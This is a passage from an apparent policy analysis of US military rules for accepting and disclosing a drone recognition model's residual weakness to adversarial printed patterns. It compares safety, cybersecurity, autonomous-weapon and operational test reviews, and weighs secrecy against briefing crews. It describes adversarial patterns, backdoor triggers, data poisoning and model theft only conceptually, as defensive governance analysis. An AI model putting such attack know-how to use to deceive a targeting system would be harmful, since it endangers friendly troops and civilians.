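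A program could also remove much of the incentive by deciding in advance to rate any potentially fatal residual weakness as at least Serious if a lower rating would depend on an assumed attack rate. Managers under the Life Cycle Management Center can already do this. The user representative would then have to concur, and the portfolio acquisition executive could question the assumption before signing.

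## Cybersecurity and autonomous-weapon reviews of the same weakness

Officials other than the one who accepts a risk under MIL-STD-882E may also have to judge a residual weakness. For the drone that mislabels vehicles near a printed pattern, a cybersecurity official decides whether the system may operate, three of the department's most senior officials may have to approve it as an autonomous weapon, and operational testers report on how it performs in realistic conditions. These reviewers use different scales and evidence, and their rules do not clearly require anyone to enter the results in the hazard tracking system.

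### Authorization to operate

Most military systems that process information need an authorization to operate. The authorizing official who grants it accepts the cybersecurity risk of running the system. Under the department's Risk Management Framework (RMF), the program determines how much damage a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause. It then installs security controls, and assessors check them. The authorizing official can grant the authorization, with or without conditions, or refuse it.

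Authorizing officials usually rate risk on NIST's five levels, from Very Low to Very High. On that scale the drone's weakness was a Low risk before the leak, but it was Serious under MIL-STD-882E. In September 2025 the department announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct as the successor to the RMF, but its 2026 manual on cyber testing still refers to the RMF.

The department also has an AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide. A September 2026 instruction on software applies the guide's requirements to AI tools used to develop the department's own software, but does not expressly extend the guide to a recognition model inside a weapon.

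### The February 2026 manual on cyber testing

Much of the evidence for an authorization comes from tests during development. The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), or DoWM 5000.103, took effect on 25 February and covers all of the department's systems, including prototypes and modified older systems. The military departments and agencies must require cyber developmental tests before every RMF authorization decision, and the program manager must give the authorizing official all current results.

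In several respects the manual is stricter about known weaknesses than MIL-STD-882E:

- Testers may not leave out a component, or change the test plan, because they know the component will fail.
- Programs must plan tests that assess changes in risk from new vulnerabilities, new attack techniques and new software releases. MIL-STD-882E leaves it to the program to notice a newly published attack.
- Tests must account for the enemy's most dangerous course of action as well as the most likely one, so a team cannot drop an attack merely because nobody has used it yet.
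- Planners must consider what happens when an enemy exploits several weaknesses at once.

These rules would be valuable for the drone, but only if the printed pattern falls within the manual's scope. The manual clearly covers some attacks on AI. A table of things for testers to examine has an entry for AI that lists corrupted training data and model parameters, attacks that extract a copy of the model, and "susceptibility of altered analytics and other attacks". The manual does not explain the last phrase.

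The cybersecurity definitions probably do not cover a pattern on the ground. A cyberspace threat has to cause harm through an information system by means such as unauthorized access, modification of information or denial of service. An enemy who places a pattern near a truck has not gained access to the drone or changed anything stored in it. A vulnerability is a weakness whose exploitation results in a security incident or a violation of the system's security policy, and a drone looking at a painted object is not obviously either.

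The manual can also be read as covering printed patterns. It defines a "cyberspace event" much more broadly, as an occurrence or condition, including a system fault, that may affect a system's behavior and lead to harm. A false label also arguably damages the integrity of the drone's information. The AI entry is only a list of examples, and "other attacks" is broad enough to include printed patterns. The cyber working group that plans the tests could therefore include them, but it could also reasonably defend leaving them out.

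The manual offers more help with backdoors. Before a test begins, experts may search the software for malicious code and backdoors. Another type of test uses automated, unusual inputs to set off hidden triggers. These methods were presumably designed for ordinary software, and an automated search could try millions of images without producing the one trigger an enemy had planted in a model.

#### Where the results go

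The program manager must give decision authorities, oversight authorities, operational test organizations and authorizing officials access to all cyber test reports. The system-safety office is not on this list. According to the web page of the Department of War's developmental test office, programs should use the results to inform acquisition decisions, security assessments, risk and authorization decisions, and plans for operational tests.

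The phrase "risk decisions" could include decisions about safety, and the official who accepts a Serious safety risk may also be the program's decision authority. Since the 2026 reforms, an Air Force portfolio acquisition executive has often held both roles. That official might receive the test report in one role and, in the other, sign a safety assessment that omits its findings.

The manual borrows vocabulary from the safety standard, including much the same definition of a safety-critical function. Its test team must recommend whether to accept or return a product whose vulnerabilities threaten such a function. But the manual does not list MIL-STD-882E as a reference, and test teams record their findings in a deficiency database, not in the hazard tracking system.

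A residual weakness may fit the manual's definition of a deficiency better than its definition of a vulnerability. A deficiency is any condition that limits the use of equipment for its intended purpose and that only a change to the design or specification can correct. Equipment can have a deficiency even if it meets its other specifications. A tester unsure whether the weakness counted as a cyber problem could still record it as a deficiency.

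### The September 2026 software instruction

The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), or DoWI 8430.01, took effect on 8 September. Its main purpose is to speed up software delivery. It applies to nearly all of the department's software, except some research and prototype work. Software must come with machine-readable evidence of what it contains, how developers built it and how secure it is.

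Developers must carry out continuous or periodic adversarial security testing under the cyber testing manual. Under the instruction, this testing covers automated build pipelines, configuration scripts, code repositories and running applications. A recognition model in use could be part of a running application, but because the tests follow the manual, it remains unclear whether they cover printed patterns.

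The instruction's security requirements include input validation, which checks that incoming data have an acceptable form. This check stops a malformed file but not a well-formed photograph of a truck beside a pattern. Most of the section on AI concerns AI that writes code. For example, it requires human review of AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions and a record of the models and datasets that developers use to generate or test software. It is unclear whether this includes the data used to train the drone's detector.

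One paragraph that could cover the printed pattern applies to each "AI-enabled capability". The responsible military department or agency must determine the risks of the particular use, set measurable performance benchmarks, and verify before deployment that the results are satisfactory. It must then keep monitoring the benchmarks while the capability is in operation. A program could include a maximum success rate for printed patterns among its benchmarks, but the paragraph doesn't require one, so a detector could pass on ordinary accuracy alone.

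Developers must track test findings "to remediation", which the testing manual defines as eliminating a risk. A weakness that nobody can remove would therefore have to be tracked indefinitely, which gives a team some reason to classify it as something other than a security finding.

The second provision, on reuse, requires software platforms to share evidence that identifies the remaining weaknesses and risks, and requires authorizing officials to accept standard evidence from one another to avoid repeating assessments. Suppose a program originally developed the drone's recognition model for a parking-lot camera, where a false label causes a wasted patrol. The next authorizing official could rely on evidence that describes the weakness accurately, even though a false label could now kill a crew. Programs can reuse evidence about how often a pattern works, subject to differences in cameras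 and conditions, but a safety team has to reassess the severity for each use.

The instruction requires the evidence for authorization to address software safety, especially for mission-critical systems, so a safety finding should reach the authorizing official. It contains no equally clear rule for sending security findings to the safety team.

### Testing under the autonomous-weapons directive

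The Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapon systems covers deceptive inputs much more clearly. It requires systems with AI to be resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing", and it requires tests to provide sufficient confidence that weapons function against adversaries who adapt and use realistic countermeasures. Testing against only a fixed set of old adversarial patterns would not provide that confidence.

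These requirements also apply to semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. The original drone is probably semi-autonomous, since its operator approves each target. A program that used the cybersecurity definitions to exclude printed patterns from its tests would therefore still have to address those patterns under the directive.

| Attack | Cyber testing manual | Software instruction | Autonomous-weapons directive |
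|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted training data | Named | Partly covered by rules on software origins and security | Covered by rules on cyberattack and the supply chain |
| Theft or copying of the model | Named | Covered by rules protecting code and development systems | Covered by cybersecurity and anti-tamper rules |
| Printed pattern, with no intrusion | Not named; "other attacks" may cover it | Not named; a performance benchmark could cover it | Covered by rules on adversarial attacks and spoofing |

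The directive also requires tests of whether developers can quickly reprogram a weapon's algorithms using new data. The drone program could use this ability to retrain the detector after an enemy starts using an adversarial pattern. Fast retraining could conflict with the safety process, since a new model may need a new risk acceptance. Testing has to show that the change has not degraded critical safety features.

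### Senior review

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Unless an exception applies, such a weapon needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff give the first approval. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

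The drone would not need this review as long as an operator selects each target. A version that fires unless a person stops it would need approval, because weapons with a human override still count as autonomous under the directive. The exceptions for supervised weapons apply only to those that defend bases, vehicles or vessels against attack and target only equipment. Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are also exempt.

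The reviewers verify a list of conditions and then decide whether to approve the weapon, without assigning a risk level. Before development, the design must account for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and the program must have plans for tests that include possible enemy actions. Before fielding, the program must have tested the weapon against those actions and have a way to notice changes in the environment or input data that could cause failures. Lawyers also review the weapon at both stages.

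This evidence should reveal a serious vulnerability to printed patterns, but the reviewers may not see the program's acceptance of the resulting safety risk. The directive's general policy cites MIL-STD-882E, but its conditions for the review do not. They cite cybersecurity, program-protection and requirements documents for system safety instead. None of the conditions expressly requires the program to show the reviewers its hazard record, the probability level it chose or the name of the official who signed the risk acceptance.

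Under the directive, the approval is in addition to other required approvals, so it does not replace that signature. It also does not require anyone to copy the reviewers' conclusions into the hazard record. A working group with representatives from policy, acquisition, testing, legal and AI offices supports the review and could ask for the record, but outsiders cannot easily check whether it does. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (October 2023) reported that the department was saying little about these reviews.

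A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those covered by the earlier approval. Retraining the detector might require a new review if it changed the model enough. A leak alone probably would not, because it changes what the enemy knows without modifying the weapon. The program would then have to rely on its monitoring to decide whether the drone needs more tests.

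The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver provision does not mention safety risk acceptance, so the program would still need to obtain it separately.

### The 2026 order to update the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI. It gave the Secretary of War 90 days to issue an updated directive on autonomy in weapons, according to New Kerala's *Trump signs major AI directive for national security framework* (2026). The memorandum also rescinded the Biden administration's policy and set up a framework that includes faster adoption, assurance and accountability.

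The deadline was 3 September. In mid-August, the Department of War's official list, *DoW Directives*, still showed the January 2023 text with no changes. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline or what a new text would change. A program preparing for a review should confirm which version is in force, since the conditions described above come from the 2023 text.

The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego quotes the memorandum's aim of eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to the department, Gallego warned against a revision that would compress testing, reduce safeguards or limit human judgment over the use of force. If the revision shortened the tests against adaptive enemies, it would weaken the clearest existing requirement to look for printed patterns. Speeding up approval while keeping those tests would do less damage.

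The memorandum also calls for adapting commercial and open-source AI for military use. This could increase the risk from a residual weakness, because an enemy could download the same open model and optimize adversarial patterns against it before a war. The program might also benefit if outside researchers found and published the weakness first.

The 2023 text of the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not require an operator to approve every target. Yet NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defense official as saying that under the directive, a human operator has always been "in the loop". A safety team that took this literally might count an operator as an independent safeguard in a weapon that has none.

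### Operational testing

Operational testers try a system with typical users in conditions close to those of war. They report on whether it is effective, suitable for use and able to survive, but they do not accept its risk. Other officials use the reports to decide about production and fielding. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees this work across the department and reports independently on the programs under the office's oversight.

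According to a summary of the rules in the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023), cybersecurity tests must use representative users and a representative environment. They may also include maintainers, network defenders, training, tactics and connected systems. The department's manual *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024) replaced separate memoranda on subjects including electromagnetic effects and cloud computing.

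The same office has a manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems, DoDM 5000.101, from December 2024. The September software instruction refers operational testers to two other documents, one on operational testing in general and one on software, so a team that followed only its references could miss the AI manual.

Operational tests are probably the best opportunity to measure how the drone's weakness affects the whole system. Laboratory tests can establish that the detector mislabels 60 percent of vehicles near a pattern, but testing the assumption that operators approve half of the false targets requires evidence from real operators under time pressure.

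Testers can collect this evidence only if the test plan includes the pattern. If the program's intelligence assessment covers missiles, jamming and computer intrusion but not printed patterns, the drone could complete its operational test without encountering one. A favorable report would then contain no evidence about the weakness, although a reader might take it as reassurance.

Timing can also separate the reviews. A program must complete the RMF assessment it needs to operate the system before the final readiness review for operational testing, so the first authorization may come before anyone has tested the pattern with a typical crew. The cyber manual requires the program manager to pass later cyber results to the authorizing official, and MIL-STD-882E requires the risk to be accepted again if data show that a safety risk is higher than previously recognized. In both cases, someone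 on the program has to recognize that the result matters to the other official.

### How acceptances conflict

The main reviews produce different kinds of decision:

| Review | Who decides | Scale | Main evidence | Route to the safety record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System safety | Official set by the risk level | High, Serious, Medium or Low | Hazard analysis and verification tests | Direct |
| Cybersecurity authorization | Authorizing official | Usually Very High to Very Low | Security assessments and cyber tests | Through the program manager, if at all |
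| Senior review | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman | Approval or refusal | Design, test results and legal review | None specified in the directive |
| Operational testing | Testers report but do not accept risk | Effectiveness, suitability and survivability | Trials with typical users | Through the program's own follow-up |

Disagreement between the two reviews is not necessarily a problem. Before the leak, an authorizing official might rate the drone's weakness Low and accept it, while a portfolio acquisition executive rates it Serious and refuses. They are answering different questions, and the program needs both signatures, so the refusal keeps the drone out of the field even if its computers are secure.

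A more dangerous case is one in which both officials accept the risk on incompatible assumptions. Suppose the safety team expects the model's details to stay secret and therefore estimates one attempted attack per 1,000 engagements. As before, this makes the risk Serious. But the cybersecurity team thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an enemy will steal the model, and its authorizing official accepts this because an operator has to approve every shot.

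If a theft would raise the attempt rate to one engagement in five, as the leak did in the earlier example, the average attempt rate is:

0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0408

Multiplying by the 0.3 chance that an attempt kills someone gives a mishap probability of about 0.012 per engagement. This is Probable, so the risk is High and should have gone to the component acquisition executive. The safety team's 0.3 already accounts for the operator's check, so that check cannot also justify ignoring the theft. With these numbers, the risk is High if the chance of theft is above about 1.2 percent. Both teams' arithmetic is correct, but each relied on a safeguard without asking what the other team knew about it.

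The drone may also go to the field without anyone formally accepting the risk. A safety engineer who reads "unintentional" narrowly may refer the printed pattern to cybersecurity as a deliberate attack. The cybersecurity team may reply that the pattern is a detector performance problem because it involves no intrusion. The drone's operator selects the targets, so the drone gets no senior review, and the operational testers' threat scenario does not include the pattern. Each office can cite a definition that supports its decision.

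The directive's testing rules should prevent this, because they apply whether or not the weapon needs senior review. But they assign the duty to military departments and agencies in general, so the program needs to name one person who is responsible for the weakness until an official accepts the risk. That person would normally be the program manager, who supplies evidence to the authorizing official and also runs the safety process.

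### Vulnerabilities that programs knew about and did not fix

Experience with ordinary cyber vulnerabilities gives some reason to doubt that a test finding will reach the right official and lead to action. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) that from 2012 to 2017 testers routinely found mission-critical vulnerabilities in weapons under development. The testers took control of systems with fairly simple tools and often went unnoticed.

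One program had corrected only one of 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment, and testers used the same weaknesses to gain control again. Program officials told the auditors that they had identified a solution but had not put it in place because of contractor error. Officials from other programs believed their systems were secure and dismissed some test results as unrealistic.

In a 2021 follow-up, the GAO found that the department had since improved its access to expertise and its use of cyber assessments, but had awarded some of the contracts the GAO examined without cybersecurity requirements. Under the 2026 manual, programs are to put cyber testing into contracts, record deficiencies, retest fixes and check the status of old findings, which would make the 2018 case harder to repeat.

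The GAO's findings cover weapons in general, not AI, so they don't show how programs treat printed patterns. They do suggest that a shared database would not be enough by itself, because the program that fixed one vulnerability in 20 already had a test report listing them. An adversarial weakness with no complete fix is probably even easier to leave unaddressed, and an attack that looks like colored noise on a sheet of paper is easy to dismiss as unrealistic.

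### One joint record or separate records

A joint record of both teams' assumptions would have prevented the inconsistency in the theft example by showing that the safety rating depended on secrecy and that the security team considered a theft fairly likely. It would also help officials confirm that they are judging the same version of the model. The reviews need much of the same evidence, such as the success rate of an attack and the behavior of operators, so programs could avoid some duplicate testing.

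There are good reasons to keep the judgments separate, however. A safety engineer can better judge whether a false label can lead to a fatal strike, while a security specialist knows more about how an enemy might obtain the model. A mistake in a single shared rating would affect every decision, but separate reviewers might notice it if they do not copy each other's conclusions. The senior reviewers also have to consider law and policy, which do not belong on a scale of mishap probability.

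Secrecy makes it hard to merge the records. A full description of a working attack, with the enemy's known capabilities, may be classified above the level many safety engineers and contractors are cleared for. Putting everything into the hazard tracking system, which contractors can also access, could expose the attack or shut out the people who maintain the hazard analysis. It would also put the whole weapon's weaknesses in one place for a spy to find.

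Linking the hazard entry and the cybersecurity entry would probably work better than merging them. The two entries could share an identifier for the weakness, and each could state the model version, the date, the assumed attack rate and the safeguards its rating relies on. The technical details of the attack could stay in a classified file. When one team changed an assumption, the other would have to check its own rating, but each official would still use their own scale to decide.

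MIL-STD-882E and the 2026 manual allow a cyber tester to join the meeting where the safety team chooses the probability level. The manual advises program managers to consider adding cyber test agencies to the group that handles system security, and the Air Force already includes test agencies in its system safety groups. Inviting a tester would take little effort, and the safety team could then learn that a theft was likely even if the tester could not discuss the details of the attack.

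## Whether operators are told of an accepted weakness

MIL-STD-882E does not require anyone to tell a system's operators about a risk that an official has accepted. The hazard tracking system may fully describe the drone's weakness to printed patterns, and a user representative may have agreed to it, yet the operator who approves the drone's targets may never have heard of it. Other rules, mainly the directive on autonomous weapons, partly fill this gap, but the program still decides how much a crew learns.

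### Concurrence, access and briefing

MIL-STD-882E provides for a user representative's concurrence and for access to the hazard record, but not for briefing the crew.

The user representative has to learn about a Serious or High risk to concur with accepting it. But the representative is a peer of the accepting official, so probably a general or a senior civilian, and the standard doesn't require them to tell operators. For a Medium risk, the standard doesn't even require the representative's concurrence.

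The Department of Defense gives both the contractor and the government access to the hazard tracking system, "with appropriate controls on data management". A drone operator works for the government, but the program decides which employees get accounts. Even an operator with an account would need a reason to search a long technical database for a problem nobody had mentioned.

Two mandatory provisions come close to requiring a briefing for operators. One requires the program office and the "user community" to communicate effectively after fielding to identify and manage new hazards and modified risks. The standard does not define the user community, which could mean crews or only their headquarters. The provision also does not clearly cover a weakness that an official accepted before fielding and that has not changed since.

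The other provision is the order of preference among mitigations. When the preferred measures are inadequate, the program should turn to procedures and training, which "should include appropriate warnings and cautions". If the drone's risk is still Serious after the program has done everything else it can, one could argue that the preferred measures were inadequate, so the crew should get training that includes a warning. A program that did not want to warn the crew could reply that "should" is only a recommendation, and that the official found the risk acceptable without further mitigation.

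MIL-STD-882E's low ranking of warnings and training may discourage disclosure, because a manager who expects little credit for a warning has little incentive to write one, particularly if security staff object. Programs should avoid relying on warnings and training alone for a Catastrophic or Critical mishap, and should not assume that a warning will work, but that does not justify withholding one.

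A program can get credit for a briefing if it tests the briefing's effect. In the drone example, operators approved half of the false targets. The program could brief a second group of operators, run the same exercise with them, and use the hazard tracking system to record any improvement.

A contract can also help inform operators by including Task 206 of the standard, an optional analysis of the hazards of operating and supporting a system. Under this task, the contractor identifies necessary warnings, cautions, emergency procedures and safety training. If the analysts list enemy patterns as a causal factor, the contractor has a clear way to get the weakness into the crew's manuals and courses.

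### Channels that reach crews

Military technical manuals use a "warning" for a hazard that could injure or kill people and a "caution" for one that could damage equipment. The drone's manual could warn that the model may label friendly vehicles as hostile. But many people handle manuals, so a detailed description of the attack would be hard to keep secret. A manual can also become outdated if the program retrains the model every month.

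The department's testing instruction, DoDI 5000.89, requires the program manager to provide a safety release, including the formal risk acceptance, before tests that involve personnel. In the Army, the release also gives operating limits and precautions. Soldiers who test the drone on a range may therefore receive a more formal account of its dangers than those who later use it in combat.

The services send urgent safety messages to units when they discover a hazard in equipment already in use. These can restrict operation until there is a fix. A safety message would suit a newly published attack on the drone's detector, but it is less likely to cover a weakness that the program accepted before fielding, because nothing new has been discovered.

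Training and classified tactics manuals are probably the best way to tell operators about an adversarial weakness, but the instructors have to know about it first. They can then show operators false labels in a simulator and let them practice checking the original image. The classified manuals can hold details that would be unsafe in an ordinary manual.

The Department of Defense's autonomous-weapons directive creates the strongest duty to use these channels. The 2023 text requires the military departments to establish and periodically review training, tactics and doctrine so that operators and commanders understand the limitations of a system's autonomy, including those that arise from "possible adversary actions". The departments must also certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities and tactics.

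These duties apply to the drone because it is a semi-autonomous weapon. If its program office knows that a printed pattern can make the model mislabel a friendly truck, a training course that never mentions deception would be hard to reconcile with the directive.

The directive does not, however, require the course to describe a particular attack, give its success rate or mention that an official accepted the risk. A slide that reads "enemy countermeasures may degrade target recognition" might satisfy it. For weapons that need senior review, the reviewers must verify before fielding that crews have and use adequate training on limitations. But that condition refers only to "realistic operational conditions" and does not repeat the words about adversary actions.

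The directive also requires the weapon's interface to give operators transparent feedback on the system's status. This would help operators notice a broken sensor but not a deceived model, which produces no fault.

The directive's weapon system safety rules are another possible channel. They guide personnel on safety concerns that present "significant mishap risk", and operators and commanders must follow them. A rule could, for example, forbid firing based only on the model's label within a certain distance of friendly troops. Operators would have to obey it even if they did not know the reason. But the directive does not require anyone to write a rule for each accepted risk.

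#### People in danger who do not operate the system

Most of these channels inform the drone's operators, who may be many miles from the danger. The crew of a friendly vehicle that the drone might hit may have no training on the drone.

With that information, the crew could look for unfamiliar panels near their parking place, move the vehicle, or report the pattern to the unit flying the drone. The directive's training requirement covers operators and commanders, so it does not clearly apply to the crew. Allied troops are even harder to inform, because secrecy rules may prevent the United States from sharing a weapon's weaknesses with them. Civilians are unlikely to be told about the weakness.

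### The Patriot incidents of 2003

US Patriot air-defense missiles killed friendly aircrew in two incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Both involved ordinary misclassification, not enemy deception. But the Patriot crews were in much the same position as the drone's operator. A computer classified what the sensor had detected, and the crews had to decide quickly whether to believe the classification.

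On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's account of its board of inquiry's findings, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the system had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The classification criteria were based on the many such missiles found worldwide. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

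The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They were fully trained, but their training had focused on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on identifying false alarms. They had also learned to react quickly and trust the system. The board found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

Ten days later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

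In *Patriot System Performance* (2005), a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Department of Defense, found that the Patriot's electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly. The same problem had appeared in many training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a robust fix. It also found that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that operators had been taught to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require changes to software, displays and training.

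The task force pointed out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot units. This created millions of opportunities for a Patriot to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could be expected to kill someone.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for many years, went further in *Patriot Wars* (2017) and his other studies of the incidents. He wrote that earlier operational tests had shown the system could misclassify what it tracked, that software upgrades had not fully fixed the problem, and that the crews' training and procedures did not adequately reflect it. He blamed the deaths partly on uncritical trust in automation, which the Army's training had encouraged.

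The Patriot record supports the claims that people in the organization knew about relevant weaknesses before the war and that crews were not trained to handle false alarms. It does not show that a warning would have saved the aircrews. The British board also listed the Tornado's identification equipment, which had probably failed, and the battery's limited communications among the contributing factors. A crew that believes a missile is about to hit it may well fire despite a warning. The one-minute deadline suggests that a useful warning has to be specific enough to change what a crew does immediately, for example by getting it to wait a few seconds to see whether the track changes.

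### Experiments on disclosed errors

Several experiments have tested what happens when people learn about an automated aid's errors. Two of them used tasks that resemble a military operator's.

In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues ran three studies with university students. With help from an automated detector, the students judged whether slides of terrain around Fort Sill, an Army post in Oklahoma, showed a camouflaged soldier. They trusted the detector at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err.

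That explanation increased trust in the detector and reliance on it even when neither was warranted. An operator who learns that the drone's model "can be confused by printed patterns" may think the problem is understood and trust every label with no obvious pattern near it.

Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands studied a rifle-mounted identification aid in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009). In a simulation, 24 participants decided whether to shoot at soldiers. The aid identified some soldiers as friendly and marked all others "unknown", including some who were friendly. The "unknown" signal was correct either 67 or 80 percent of the time. Participants who knew the figure adjusted their willingness to shoot more appropriately than those who had to work it out from experience. The researchers concluded that users should know how reliable such systems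 are.

A reliability figure may be less useful when the errors depend on what an enemy does. Suppose the drone's labels are correct 98 percent of the time in tests without attacks. An operator who remembers that figure will be overconfident when the enemy puts out patterns. But if operators hear that the attack works 60 percent of the time, they may become too suspicious of the labels when there is no attack.

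Describing the circumstances in which a model fails may work better. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), Cabrera, Perer and Hong gave people short descriptions of how well a model performed on particular types of input. Their 225 participants detected fake reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. The descriptions could make people and the model together more accurate by helping people notice the model's failures and by leading them to rely on it more where it was more accurate than they were.

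These results favor specific information over a general warning, but none of the three experiments included an adversary who could respond. If operators learn to distrust patterns that look like colored noise, an enemy may switch to realistic dummy launchers. The participants also did not face a soldier's time pressure or danger. To learn how a briefing affects its own crews, a program office will have to test it, and the testers who play the enemy should know what the briefing contains.

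### The value of secrecy

The main argument for telling operators is that they can act on the information. A drone operator can examine the original image, ask a unit on the ground for confirmation or choose a different approach. Operators can also recognize an attack and report it, which gives the program data it could hardly get otherwise. Without a warning, they may dismiss a strange label as an ordinary glitch. The moral argument is that soldiers bear risks that an executive has accepted on their behalf. They do not normally get to consent to each danger, which makes it more important that they can protect themselves.

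The main argument against telling operators is that a briefing can leak. Hundreds of operators may attend it, some may talk, and the enemy may capture a manual. Many operators may also lack the clearance to read a test report that describes a working attack.

The drone example can show how these arguments compare. Suppose a briefing reduces the share of false targets that operators approve from half to a fifth. The chance that an attempted deception kills someone then falls from 0.3 to 0.12 (0.6 × 0.2). As before, the enemy attempts the deception in one engagement in 1,000 if it doesn't know about the weakness and one in five if it does.

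If the enemy certainly doesn't know, the mishap probability without a briefing is 0.0003 per engagement. A briefing lowers this only if the chance of a leak is below about 0.75 percent, since a leak would make attacks 200 times as frequent. If the enemy may already know, secrecy is worth much less:

| Chance that the enemy already knows | Mishap probability without a briefing | Highest chance of a leak at which a briefing still helps |
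|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0003 | About 0.75% |
| 5% | 0.0033 | About 9% |
| 20% | 0.012 | About 38% |
| 100% | 0.06 | Any |

The rates are invented, but the pattern should hold more widely. Secrecy is valuable when the enemy is unlikely to discover the weakness independently, and its value falls quickly as discovery becomes more likely. That chance may be considerable for adversarial patterns, because researchers publish new attacks and attacks often transfer between models. A program that adapts an open model should be especially careful about assuming that the enemy knows less than the program's own crews.

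A leak reveals only what the briefing contained, so a program can reduce the harm from a leak by choosing the contents carefully. The calculation leaves this out because it assumes that every leak reveals a usable attack.

#### Vague warnings

A warning that is too vague can also do harm. Suppose operators hear only that "the model can be deceived", and respond by rejecting, more or less at random, one in five of the labels they would otherwise have approved. They then approve 40 percent of false targets instead of 50 percent, and the chance that an attack kills someone falls from 0.3 to 0.24. But every day, whether or not the enemy is using patterns, they also reject a fifth of the real launchers they would have struck, and some of those launchers may go on to kill friendly troops.

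Operators could also respond by switching the model off. This removes the weakness, but it may leave them slower and less accurate. Alternatively, a crew that has read dozens of general warnings may also ignore a warning about this weakness.

### Options between silence and full disclosure

A program can tell crews how to behave without telling them how the attack works. The main options for the drone are:

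| What the crew learns | What the crew can do with it | What the enemy gains from a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Rely on ordinary training | Nothing |
| The model can be deceived | Be more cautious in general, or stop using the model | Very little, since this is true of all such models |
| Conditions in which not to rely on the label | Get a second source of information in those conditions | Knowledge of when operators will be most careful |
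| Visible signs of an attack | Recognize it, reject the target and report it | Confirmation that the program expects this type of attack |
| The pattern itself and its success rate | Practice against the real attack | A working attack |

For most crews, the best choice is probably to tell them when to distrust the system and what visible signs to look for. An instruction might read: "Do not rely on the vehicle label where the enemy has recently held the ground. Check the original image for unusual panels or markings, and confirm the target with a second source." An enemy who captured this would learn that panels were a concern, but would still have to design one that worked. The pattern and the trial results could stay with the test team and a few instructors.

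The conditions have to be narrow enough to be practical. "Do not use near friendly troops" would prevent the mishap, but it would also stop the drone from doing its job, which is to search for enemy vehicles near friendly troops. The enemy could also exploit a strict rule by scattering cheap panels to slow the drone down, though that would do much less harm than a strike on a friendly crew.

Crews should at least know that the errors can be deliberate. Presenting the rule as a precaution against random errors would reveal even less, but an operator who thinks that errors are random will expect the next label to be right. If an enemy caused the first error, there may well be another pattern beside the next truck.

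The accepting official needs to know whether the program has decided to tell operators about the weakness, because that decision affects the risk rating. Suppose the team assumes that operators will stop half of the false targets, based on exercises with briefed operators. If security staff then cancel the briefing, operators may stop fewer. The hazard record should therefore state what the operators in the exercises knew. A user representative could also make a crew briefing a condition of concurring.

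Operators may need a new briefing whenever the model changes. A retrained detector may resist the pattern that fooled the earlier version but fail under new conditions, and an operator who remembers the old advice would guard against the wrong conditions.

### Proposals in Congress in 2026

Members of Congress proposed several measures in 2026 that would spread information about weaknesses in military AI. All of them would mainly inform officials.

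#### The House reporting program

The largest proposal is Section 1501 of the draft text for the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, the annual defense policy bill. It would create a central program for reporting, tracking, analyzing and fixing AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Department of Defense. The drone's weakness would count as a vulnerability because it creates a safety risk, and the draft makes no exception for a weakness whose risk an official has already accepted.

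Reports would go to a single designated official, who would sort them by whether they needed a response across the department, within one program or locally. For the most serious group, the department would have to prepare a corrective action plan and confirm that the mitigation measures, "if any", were in place before operational use continued. The words "if any" might allow a plan with no mitigation measures to satisfy the requirement when nobody can fix the weakness.

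Crews could use the program to report upward. The draft would protect service members, civilian employees and contractors from retaliation for reports made in good faith. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley, notes that the protection bars adverse contract action only if the report is the sole basis for it. Wiley also warns that contractors may hesitate to share unfinished models with the government if they have to report vulnerabilities so broadly.

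The official would decide whether to pass information down to crews. The official could issue alerts, guidance and recommendations "as appropriate", and the program would emphasize sharing lessons learned, also as appropriate. An alert could reach every drone unit, but the draft does not require one. Congress would receive unclassified annual reports, with an optional classified annex, on the number of incidents and vulnerabilities and any significant trends.

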